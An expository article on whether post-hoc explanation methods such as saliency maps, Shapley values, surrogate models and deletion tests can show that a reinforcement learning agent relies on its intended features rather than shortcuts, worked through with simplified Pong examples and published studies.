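# Can post-hoc explanations show that a reinforcement learning agent relies on the intended features?

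## What a post-hoc explanation of an agent is, and what it is asked to check

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score. Most of the best-known agents are deep neural networks, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside such a network why it picks one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices. Some of its methods build agents whose rules a person can read from the start. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an agent's behaviour that a researcher constructs after the agent has finished training, without changing it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers, and *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes the field's work as mostly post-hoc.

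One use of a post-hoc explanation is to check whether an agent relies on the features its designers intended. An agent can score well in training while relying on unintended features, and then fail when those features change. Establishing whether an explanation can reveal or rule out such reliance is harder than much of the literature implies.

### Policies, features and scores

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. At each step the agent receives a state, here the picture on the screen, and chooses an action (up, down or stay). The game then moves to the next state, and the agent gets a reward of plus one if the opponent has missed the ball or minus one if the agent has. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for a little less. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the expected return and produces a policy, a rule that gives the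 probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s.

A state consists of features. In Pong, a feature can be a pixel or a patch of pixels, or the position of the ball if another program has already located the objects in the image. Designers usually have a view about which features a sound policy should depend on. For Pong, these intended features would be the ball's position and motion and the position of the agent's paddle.

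The reward doesn't encode any such view, because the agent gets the same point however it wins it. Pong's computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so during training the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent could play quite well by following the opponent's paddle. A feature like this, which predicts the right action in training but may not elsewhere, is called a shortcut. As long as the ball and the opposing paddle move together, an agent that uses the shortcut and one that uses the ball will get similar scores, and their games will look alike to a spectator. More generally, Bekkemoen (2023) argues in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* that explanations are needed because the return may leave out what matters once the agent is in use, such as coping with a changed environment, since nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

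### The main kinds of explanation

Many post-hoc methods produce attributions, which score each input feature by its influence on an output. When the input is an image, researchers draw the scores over it as a heat map called a saliency map.

Gradient-based attributions take the least computation. The researcher computes the derivative of the policy's output with respect to each input feature. A large value means that a tiny change in that feature would move the output a lot. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that the change a gradient picks out may have no physical meaning, because it leads towards images that the game would never draw. They prefer perturbation, in which the researcher alters part of the input and runs the policy again. The researcher must then choose what to put in place of the original pixels. For example, covering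 the ball in a game with a plain grey square removes the ball but also adds four edges and a colour that were not there before.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the probability of the chosen action. Imagine hiding all the features and then revealing them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the action's probability at the moment when i appears, taken over all possible orders:

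$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[\,v(\text{features before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\,\big]$$

where v is the probability of the action when the agent knows only the listed features. The values add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. SHAP, a name that turns up constantly in this literature, is a family of methods for approximating them.

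*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) compares two self-driving vehicles at a junction, where a road sign shows a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). Vehicle A follows the direction, or picks at random if it cannot see it. Vehicle B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". When the whole sign is visible, both vehicles always turn right, but their Shapley values differ. For vehicle A, revealing the direction always raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and distance gets 0. For vehicle B, whichever feature is revealed first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

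The example depends on knowing what each vehicle does when part of the sign is hidden, but a trained network needs a value for every feature, so the researcher has to decide how to fill in the hidden ones. Beechey and colleagues mostly average over the states the agent visits that match the visible features. The main alternative fills in the hidden features without regard to the visible ones, which can produce impossible combinations. The choice matters a good deal for detecting shortcuts. Beechey and colleagues point out that averaging over visited states can give credit to a feature the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use. In Pong, this could give the opponent's paddle some of the credit even if the agent uses only the ball.

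Shapley values also require the output to vary, because they divide up that variation. In *ReShap* (2026), which applies SHAP to agents playing Atari games, one Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action throughout the recorded play, and its attributions were negligible.

To build a surrogate, a researcher records the actions the policy chose in many states, then fits a simpler model to imitate those choices. Saulières finds 34 papers that explain a policy this way. Half of them use decision trees, which reach an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. A person can read such a tree, at least if it is small.

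A counterfactual state is a real state altered slightly so that the agent would have chosen a different action. The difference between the two states is supposed to show what mattered to the agent's choice. For games with images, researchers often use a second neural network to generate the altered picture, but the results are mixed. Saulières reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man example in which the character is missing from the generated screen.

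Finally, some methods summarise behaviour. One, HIGHLIGHTS, uses the agent's own estimates of future reward to find the moments where the choice of action matters most, and shows short clips of play around them. These clips can help viewers learn what an agent does, but they don't identify the features it used, so viewers have to guess what it was responding to.

### A saliency map, step by step

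Greydanus and colleagues apply their perturbation method to a network that takes a greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels, combines it with a memory of earlier frames, and outputs one raw score for each action. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

To score the region around pixel (i, j), the researcher first makes a blurred copy A of the current frame I, and blends it into the original using a mask M. The mask is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance:

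$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

(The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.) The result is the original frame with one smudge on it. If the smudge lands on the ball, the ball's pixels spread out and its exact position becomes less certain. The researcher then runs the policy on the smudged frame, with all earlier frames left as they were, and takes half the squared change in the raw scores u as the importance of that region:

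$$S(i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(\text{original}) - u(\text{smudged}) \rVert^2$$

Doing this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 runs of the network per frame. The grid of results, enlarged and coloured, is the saliency map.

The score S can rank a region that has no effect on the agent's action probabilities above one that changes its preferred action. Suppose the raw scores for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0, so up is the most likely action. Blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0. The preferred action is now to stay, and S is ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Now suppose that blurring a piece of the wall changes the original scores to 3, 2 and 1. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the probability of each action stays the same. Yet S is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, which makes the wall appear more important than the ball. The formula allows this, but how often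 it happens in practice is an empirical question. Greydanus and colleagues chose raw scores over probabilities because the maps were sharper. Blurring also leaves plain background unchanged, so a patch well away from any object scores about zero whatever role it plays in the decision.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent shows how much interpretation a saliency map needs. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers had supposed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism by carrying out a precise series of moves, and that it had overfitted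 to this one opponent.

This may well be right, but the method blurs only the current frame, and the network has a memory. A policy that had inferred the ball's path from earlier frames would also respond little to blurring the ball in the current one. Greydanus and colleagues recognise that memory matters for things like the ball's velocity, and describe their experiments on memory as preliminary. The dark ball shows only that blurring it in that frame changed the raw scores very little, not that the agent does not use the ball.

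### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who offers an explanation of an agent may be claiming any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the explanation reproduces the agent's actions. Fidelity measures this as the share of the policy's actions that a surrogate or other explanation reproduces on a given set of states. A decision tree that picks the same action as the network in 950 of 1,000 recorded states has a fidelity of 95% on those states.

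A stronger claim is that the explanation identifies the features on which the policy's output depends. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it does this. Whether the output depends on those features is a matter of what the policy would do if they were different, and a record of its behavior when they were unchanged may contain little evidence about that.

The third claim is that these features are the intended ones. Measuring the network cannot settle this alone, because someone has to say what the designers intended. In practice, a person usually judges the explanation's plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to them, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility is a risky substitute for the third claim, which matters only if the second one holds. A saliency map with a bright spot on the ball looks right to anyone who has played Pong, even when the policy is doing something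 else.

At the junction, the explanation "It turns right because the sign points right" has perfect fidelity for both vehicles. It is faithful for vehicle A but incomplete for vehicle B, because it omits B's reliance on the text "10 miles". A designer would want to know about that reliance because, taken as a general rule, it would make B turn right at any sign reading "10 miles", including one that points left.

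Authors do not distinguish consistently between "fidelity" and "faithfulness". Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put "fidelity and faithfulness" under a single heading and measure both by removing the features, states or data that an explanation marks as critical and seeing how far the agent's performance falls. Deletion curves, which track the policy's support for an action as features are removed one after another, are a similar test. Zhang and colleagues report an evaluation of "explanation fidelity", describe the explanations as faithful, and summarise the result by saying that their method accurately predicts behaviour. When a paper reports "high fidelity", readers therefore have to check which test it used.

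A claim about a surrogate can easily be mistaken for a claim about the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which uses a set of logical rules as the surrogate, reports that two of the input features appear "almost unnecessary to the representation of the agent's policy". Strictly, this means only that the rules hardly need those two features.

### What people claim for explanations in practice

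*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists who wants explanations and why: developers want to know why an agent is failing, users want to know whether to trust it, and regulators want accountability. Validation is the most ambitious of the three purposes Cheng and colleagues give for the field, which are to let people "understand, validate, and refine learned policies".

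*COOL-MC* (2026) examines a policy for ordering blood platelets. Formal verification, a mathematical analysis of the policy's possible behaviour, gives the probability that stocks run out, and explanation methods are meant to show why the policy orders as it does. One of these methods shuffles the values of a single feature across states and records how often the policy's action changes. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same test to a medical policy and interprets frequent changes as strong dependence on the feature. This is a claim of faithfulness and doesn't establish whether a doctor would want the policy to depend on that feature.

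In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run the air compressors of a tool factory. On a representative day of factory data, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. Its inputs were the system pressure, a short forecast of demand, and the current level of each compressor. They averaged gradients over 800 randomly generated states and computed SHAP values on 120 more. Pressure ranked first under both methods in every configuration, generally followed by the nearest forecast. They write that the gradient analysis confirms that the policy "relies primarily on physically grounded and temporally informative features", and that "transparent validation" supports trustworthy deployment. But they also call for more research on rare and adversarial conditions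 before such agents are used where safety is critical.

The agreement between the two methods is some evidence of what the network depends on, at least for random states, which may not resemble those in a factory. It is much weaker evidence that the agent avoided a shortcut, because the designers chose all three kinds of input for their relevance to the task. The inputs therefore included no obviously wrong feature that the analysis could have revealed.

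Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on an agent that had been through only five rounds of training. This time SHAP ranked the level of one compressor highest, ahead of pressure. They suggest that this ranking may reflect noise or arbitrary patterns, and conclude that explanations are informative only once a policy has reached a reasonable level of performance and plausibility. A simpler reading is that SHAP was right and the barely trained network did depend mostly on that compressor. If we accept expected rankings as confirmation and dismiss unexpected ones as noise, the explanation can never show that an agent relies on unintended features.

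## Why matching an agent's actions does not settle which features it uses

A stripped-down version of Pong is enough to show how an explanation can match nearly all of an agent's actions and still name the wrong feature. Heights run from 0 to 9, and the agent receives four numbers: the height b of the ball, the height e of the opponent's paddle, the height p of its own paddle, and the displayed score s. At each step it moves up or down. Policy A moves up with probability σ(b − p), and policy B with probability σ(e − p), where σ is the sigmoid function,

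$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-x)}$$

which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5, large positive numbers into probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers into probabilities near 0. So A follows the ball, B follows the opponent's paddle, and neither uses the score.

Suppose a researcher records 100 states, and e equals b in 98 of them. In those 98 states the two policies have identical probabilities. For example, with the ball and the opposing paddle both at 7 and the agent's paddle at 4, each policy moves up with probability 0.95. The explanation "it follows the ball" therefore matches B's most likely action in at least 98 of the 100 states, even though it is false of B. It may match in all 100, since the ball and the opposing paddle can be at different heights and still be on the same side of the agent's paddle.

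Recording more play of the same kind wouldn't help. The ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to a recorded action measures how strongly that action favours one policy over the other. Where e equals b, this ratio is exactly 1, so these states provide no evidence, however many are recorded. All the evidence comes from states where e and b differ. With the ball at 7, the opposing paddle at 2 and the agent's paddle at 4, policy A moves down with probability 0.05 and policy B with probability 0.88, so a single downward move favours B by about 19 to 1. A researcher who also tried the explanation "it follows the opponent's paddle" would find that it fits all 100 states, but someone satisfied with 98% has no reason to try it.

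### Correlations that the agent creates itself

In Pong, the ball and the opposing paddle move together because of how the opponent works. An agent's own behaviour can create similar correlations, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small maze and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can always see its location, but it sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour while it is still wandering about. Once it has learned to take the upper route after green and the lower route after purple, it can choose the goal from its location alone and forget the signal.

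The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what would happen if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the features that the agent keeps from state s, and R the reward for action a. Policy π confounds these features if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same mismatch holds for the next state. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits. On the right, "do" means setting the features to those values by hand and considering every state compatible with them, visited or not. Along the agent's usual routes, arriving at the green goal always earns +1. If someone put the agent there, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

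Confounding can make a necessary feature look dispensable, as it does with the signal, and can also make an irrelevant feature sufficient to determine the agent's actions. In another of their examples, an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, so it could choose every action using only the clock.

Suau and colleagues tested this by training agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from the current policy's play. They then added ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one route to the other. The agents' returns on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled into their preferred routes. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored experience, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps but got worse when it held only 10,000. These are tiny grid worlds, and the paper does not establish how common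 the problem is in realistic settings. It does cite earlier saliency-map evidence of agents using background clouds and game timers.

The correlation can become strong well before the agent is perfect. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses a corridor where the agent must collect a key before going to a door. Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the last cell. The figure rises to 98.2%, almost exactly that of the toy game, if the agent takes the best action 70% of the time, and to 99.9% if it does so 90% of the time. The better the agent gets, the harder it is to tell from its recorded play whether it moves right because it has the key or because it is in the last cell.

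### What agreement scores leave open

Researchers still judge many explanations by how well they reproduce the agent's actions. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent surrogate method for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to accelerate. It therefore measures fidelity by the squared difference between the surrogate's action and the policy's. The method divides the states into regions, fits a linear formula in each, and drops any feature whose removal barely raises the error. If two features nearly always coincide, dropping either one barely raises the error as long as the other stays. When the method has only recorded play to work from, this step could easily discard the feature the policy uses.

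ORCAID is partly protected against this because it does not fit the surrogate to recorded play alone. It groups the visited states into clusters, adds random noise to the continuous features at the cluster centres, and runs the policy on the results. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the toy game, this would give the gap between the ball and the opposing paddle a standard deviation of about 1.9 heights, which should be enough to expose policy B. But yes-or-no features get no noise, so two that always coincided in recorded play would still coincide.

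A policy graph replaces each state with a small set of true-or-false statements and records how often the agent took each action when those statements were true. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) tested such graphs on Cartpole, a task in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The researchers built a second agent that always took the action the graph predicted. With ten statements taken from earlier work, this agent often let the pole fall, because none of the statements could describe a pole that leans but is stable because the cart is moving. After the researchers added two statements to cover this case, the second agent succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the original.

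Despite this apparently near-perfect match, the two agents' average cart movements over the same starting scenarios had a correlation of only 0.26. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph captures the agent's general strategy but may not explain individual runs precisely. Matching an agent's success rate is an even weaker test than matching its actions. The choice of statements also limits what a graph can reveal. If the statements for the toy game covered only the ball and the agent's own paddle, the graph would explain all of policy B's play in terms of the ball, because it could not include any other features.

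In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) test attributions by measuring agreement, the share of states in which the action predicted from the attributions matches the agent's preferred action. Each feature votes for the action to which it contributes most, and the action with the most votes is the prediction. Either only features within a certain reach of the agent vote, or distant features count for less. The researchers define reach using their own knowledge of each game. The best score was 0.68, for a version of Pac-Man that gives the agent the positions of objects directly. For games played from images, the best scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.46.

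An account with a score this low must be missing something, since it gets more than half of the actions wrong. High scores are harder to interpret. If an attribution method in the toy game wrongly gave the ball all of the opposing paddle's credit, the votes would be the same whenever the ball and that paddle were level, and the agreement score would hardly change.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* notes part of this problem, which is that summaries built from a limited set of trajectories typically come with no formal check on how closely they reflect the true decision process. One of its own metrics, the activation rate, still measures how well the extracted rules align with the agent's behaviour.

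### What attributions cannot guarantee

Many attribution methods run the policy on altered inputs instead of just watching it play, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this isn't enough in general to settle which features the policy uses. Its theorems apply to attributions with two properties, and they cover models that turn inputs into numbers, including policies that output action probabilities.

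An attribution method is complete if the scores φ add up to the difference between the model's output on the input x and its average output on a set of reference inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Here μ is the distribution of reference inputs, which supply the replacement values for hidden features. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one.

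The theorems also require two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some reference inputs must fall outside the neighbourhood the researcher is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

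To illustrate the construction with one feature, suppose the probability of moving up depends only on e, which can now take any value from 0 to 9, and the reference values are spread evenly over that range. The other features then get an attribution of 0, and by completeness e gets the whole difference between f(e) and the average of f. One policy moves up with probability 0.65 whatever e is, so its average is also 0.65 and e gets an attribution of 0 in a state with e = 6. For another policy, the probability falls in a straight line from 0.65 at e = 0 to 0.55 at e = 5, climbs in a straight line to 0.75 at e = 7, and then rises more slowly to 0.80 at e = 9. This policy is clearly sensitive to the opponent's paddle around e = 6, but its probability at 6 and its average over the whole range are both 0.65, so e again gets an attribution of 0.

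The general proof works the same way. One can keep any behaviour near the input fixed and change the model farther away until the average produces any chosen attribution.

Now imagine an auditor who reads the attribution and decides whether to flag the feature as one that affects the output near this input. Sensitivity is the auditor's chance of flagging a model that does depend on the feature, and specificity is the chance of clearing a model that doesn't. Both are measured on the model for which the auditor does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on the attribution,

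$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin or flagging everything also achieves a total of 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means. In the example, the auditor sees 0 for both policies and must treat them alike, so any rule that does better on one does worse on the other.

This worst-case result concerns dependence near one input and doesn't imply that half of all attributions mislead in practice. If the researcher fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones and computes Shapley values exactly, a feature that never affects the output gets a value of zero. A nonzero value therefore shows that the output depends on the feature somewhere, but a value of zero doesn't show that the policy ignores it. So these values are better evidence that a policy uses a shortcut than that it doesn't.

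Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether this problem also arises in networks trained in the ordinary way, using ten networks for each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range to find which ones the output was most sensitive to, then checked whether attributions picked out the same features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and some related local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on images. None of these networks was a reinforcement learning policy, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur after ordinary training, but not how often it affects agents.

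### Recovering what an agent expects to happen

People sometimes want to know what an agent is trying to bring about, as well as which features it responds to. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) criticises earlier explanations for picking out only the statements relevant to a single action, when people tend to look for goals. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield argue that it is in general impossible, after ordinary training, to recover an agent's intended outcomes, meaning the future states it expects its actions to lead to.

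Their argument concerns agents that learn a value Q(s, a), the return they expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose that from the starting state, moving up leads to state 1 and moving down leads to state 2. In each, one final move earns 2 points and the other earns 1. A fully trained agent gives both opening moves a value of 2. Someone who sees only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent expects to take, because the value doesn't include the steps that lead to the return.

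The theorem rules out any post-hoc interpretation wherever several optimal policies exist, but the proof does not support so broad a claim. Someone with the agent's full table of values and a copy of the game could simulate what follows each opening move. A better argument for the conclusion is that such a simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. It stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust, and simulating the real game would not directly reveal that mistaken expectation.

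Their remedy is to record the missing information during training. Each time the agent updates a value, it also updates a belief map H, which counts the future states and actions that contributed to that value, with later ones discounted. If R(s′, a′) is the reward for taking action a′ in state s′, then

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{s', a'} H(s, a)[s', a'] \, R(s', a')$$

This holds exactly when the agent stores its values in a table and both Q and H start at zero. The guarantee fails for deep networks, though the belief maps still looked informative in the experiments. In either case, an auditor who receives a finished agent without a belief map cannot record one afterwards.

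### Recorded behaviour and chosen queries

Someone who can run the policy on inputs of their own choosing has a much better chance of finding out which features it uses. In the toy game, two queries are enough to tell the policies apart. With the ball at 7 and the agent's paddle at 4, moving the opposing paddle from 7 to 2 leaves policy A's probability of moving up at 0.95 but lowers policy B's from 0.95 to 0.12.

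Suau and colleagues used a query like this to check that policy confounding was to blame in the maze. They changed only the signal in the agent's stack of remembered observations, from green to purple, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect in the upper right of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, the effect had disappeared there and grown at the start of the maze. Recordings of the trained agent's normal runs could not have shown this, because the signal and the route always matched in those runs.

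Suau later repeated the test on agents trained with two variants of PPO. One variant scales each update by the return that followed an action, and the other by how much that return exceeded what the agent expected. Agents trained with the first variant largely ignored the signal after the start, while those trained with the second used it throughout the maze. So a fairly technical choice in training can change which features an agent relies on.

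There is also a guarantee for queries to set against the impossibility theorems. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L for each unit of change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries within a distance δ will detect a dependence of size ε with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and will never flag a feature that has no effect there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the dependence 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that might matter jointly, and for a group of ten the same task takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is cheap for most policies, but an image has thousands of pixels.

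Attribution methods may still work for some controllers, because trained policies may be simpler than the theorems allow for. Most of these methods recover a linear model correctly, and an agent with three or four inputs may be close to linear over the states that matter. But a researcher would need to check this for the policy in question, most naturally by querying it.

Queries show only how the policy responds to inputs the researcher chose, and the game may never produce those inputs. Researchers can avoid this by changing the game's own state, for instance by moving the paddle and letting the game redraw the screen.

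### When a good fit would be enough

Fidelity can still help distinguish between explanations, depending on which states the researcher tests. Suppose two explanations predict different actions in a share d of the test states. If one describes the policy perfectly, the other will have a fidelity of exactly 1 − d. A score above 1 − d for one explanation therefore rules out the other as a complete description of the policy on those states. In the 100 recorded states of the toy game, d is at most 0.02, so "it follows the ball" would have to score more than 98% to rule out policy B. If the two explanations never disagree on those states, no score could rule it out.

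Suppose the researcher sets the ball and both paddles to independent random heights. The two explanations then predict different actions in 33% of states (counting a tie as a move down). "It follows the ball" would match 100% of policy A's actions and about 67% of policy B's, so the researcher could tell the two policies apart.

How well an explanation matches the agent's actions can show which feature the agent uses, but only among features that vary separately in the test states. If a test moves the ball independently of the opposing paddle, the agent could still be using some other feature that moves with the ball. Varying every input independently would solve this problem, but it would also create many states that could never occur in play.

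Even then, scoring only the most likely action can miss a feature that the agent relies on slightly. A policy that moves up with probability σ(0.9b + 0.1e − p) follows mostly the ball but also, slightly, the opponent's paddle. Whenever the ball is above or below the agent's own paddle, this policy's most likely action is the one that the ball alone would predict, so the explanation "it follows the ball" would score over 95% even on the fully randomised states. The influence of the opponent's paddle is visible only in the probabilities. With the ball at 7, the opponent's paddle at 2 and the agent's paddle at 4, this policy moves up with probability 0.92, compared with 0.95 for policy A.

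## How a deletion test is run, and its results for reinforcement learning agents

The deletion test is a common way to check an attribution by querying the policy. It deletes the features the attribution ranks highest and measures how far the policy's support for its original action falls. In *RISE*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the version that later work on agents adopted. They objected to judging saliency maps against outlines that people had drawn around objects. If a classifier recognised cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful map would highlight the grass and match an outline of the cow poorly.

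The deletion test avoids this problem by leaving out people's views about which features ought to matter. It therefore tests faithfulness, regardless of whether the features are the intended ones.

### The procedure

The researcher takes a state, notes the policy's preferred action a, and ranks the features by their attributions. They delete the top feature by replacing it with a value such as zero, run the policy on the altered state, and record the probability the policy now assigns to a. They then delete the next feature without restoring the first, repeat the measurement, and continue until no features are left. With images, they usually delete pixels in batches to save time.

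If h₀ is the original probability of a, and hₖ its probability after k of the n deletions, the deletion curve plots these values against the share of features deleted. The deletion score is the area under the curve:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{h_{k-1} + h_k}{2}$$

Papers mostly report the area under the curve (AUC), under the name "deletion score" or "deletion AUC". A low score is good because it means the probability fell soon after the deletions began. The score is supposed to capture deletion sharpness, which is a steep fall at the start of the curve.

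Simpler versions of the test don't use a curve. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of agents, masks the important features all at once, for instance with zeros, and compares the policy's outputs before and after. It also masks the unimportant features, which should make little difference. Cheng and colleagues describe the same two checks, but measure the agent's performance instead of the policy's outputs.

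### Deletion in the toy game

In the simplified Pong described earlier, policy A moves up with probability σ(b − p) and policy B with probability σ(e − p). If the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 7 and the agent's paddle is at 3, both policies move up with probability 0.98. The table shows how that probability changes when a researcher replaces the four inputs with 0, one after another.

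| Policy | Order of deletion | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | opponent, own paddle, ball, displayed score | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | ball, opponent, own paddle, displayed score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| B | opponent, ball, displayed score, own paddle | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
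| A | ball, own paddle, opponent, displayed score | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In the first row, setting the opponent's paddle to 0 puts it below the agent's own paddle, so policy B almost always moves down. Setting the agent's paddle to 0 as well makes the two heights equal, and the probability settles at 0.50. Deleting the other two inputs has no effect. In the second row, the explanation wrongly ranks the ball first. Deleting the ball has no effect, so the probability falls one step later and the test correctly gives this ranking a worse score.

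The third row is more of a problem for the test. Policy B depends on its own paddle exactly as much as on the opponent's, since only the difference between them matters. Yet B's score is best when its own paddle is ranked last, behind two features that B never uses. Once the opponent's paddle is set to 0, the agent's paddle at 3 is the only thing making B move down, and deleting it brings the probability of moving up back to 0.50. A ranking therefore gets a low deletion score if it orders features by how much they *support* the action relative to their replacement values, not by how much the output depends on them. The probability also drops equally sharply at the start in the first and third rows, although their areas differ by a factor of two.

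Beating chance on this test is fairly easy. Policy B's deletion score averages 0.65 over all 24 possible orders, so even the ranking that puts the ball first does better than a random ranking does on average.

In the last row, policy A scores 0.45 under its own correct ranking, the same as policy B under the ranking in the first row. A reader couldn't tell from the two scores alone which agent follows the ball, and would have to check which deletion caused the fall. Deleting the ball caused it for policy A, and deleting the opponent's paddle caused it for policy B.

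### Insertion, the reverse test

In an insertion test, the researcher starts with every feature deleted and restores them in order of rank, so a larger area is better. Policy B's probability of moving up starts at 0.50 and jumps to almost 1 when the opponent's paddle is restored. Its insertion score is 0.93 for the ranking in the first row of the table and 0.81 for the ranking that puts the ball first. Policy A again scores 0.93 under its own ranking.

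For the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For the insertion test, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because restoring pixels on a blank canvas creates hard-edged shapes that a classifier may misidentify, such as an oval it takes for a balloon.

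Insertion and deletion can give different results for the same explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes insertion as testing whether restoring the identified features reproduces the model's original response. Vehicle B at the junction turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". Restoring either feature makes it turn right every time, so the explanation scores well on insertion. But deleting either one changes nothing while the other remains visible, so the deletion curve is flat at first, even for a correct explanation. A poor deletion score may therefore mean that the policy has a backup feature, rather than that the explanation is wrong.

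*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion over insertion because the first deletions leave an image close to the original, while insertion begins with a blank image that is far from anything real. However, the paper's own method also outperformed the others on deletion. The paper also finds that maps that spread importance over more of the image tend to do better on insertion, while more concentrated maps do better on deletion.

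RISE, the explanation method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside the tests, is now a standard baseline in these comparisons. It covers random parts of an image many times and gives each pixel a high score if the model's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. With a standard classifier on the ImageNet photo collection, RISE had a better (lower) deletion score than the three other methods, at 0.108 against 0.122 to 0.142. It also had the best insertion score, at 0.727 against 0.694 for the runner-up.

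### Early results on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied this kind of scoring to reinforcement learning in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained DQN agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five explanation methods on 1,000 states from each game. Two of the methods were RISE and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. A third, Occlusion Sensitivity, slides a plain square across the screen. LIME removes different combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results. SARFA highlights regions where a change specifically lowers the agent's support for the chosen action.

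They used only the insertion test because they thought deletion was too similar to the way these methods make their maps. The concern is reasonable because a method that blacks out patches and records the effect has already run much of the deletion test, so a good deletion score is partly a check that the map was calculated correctly.

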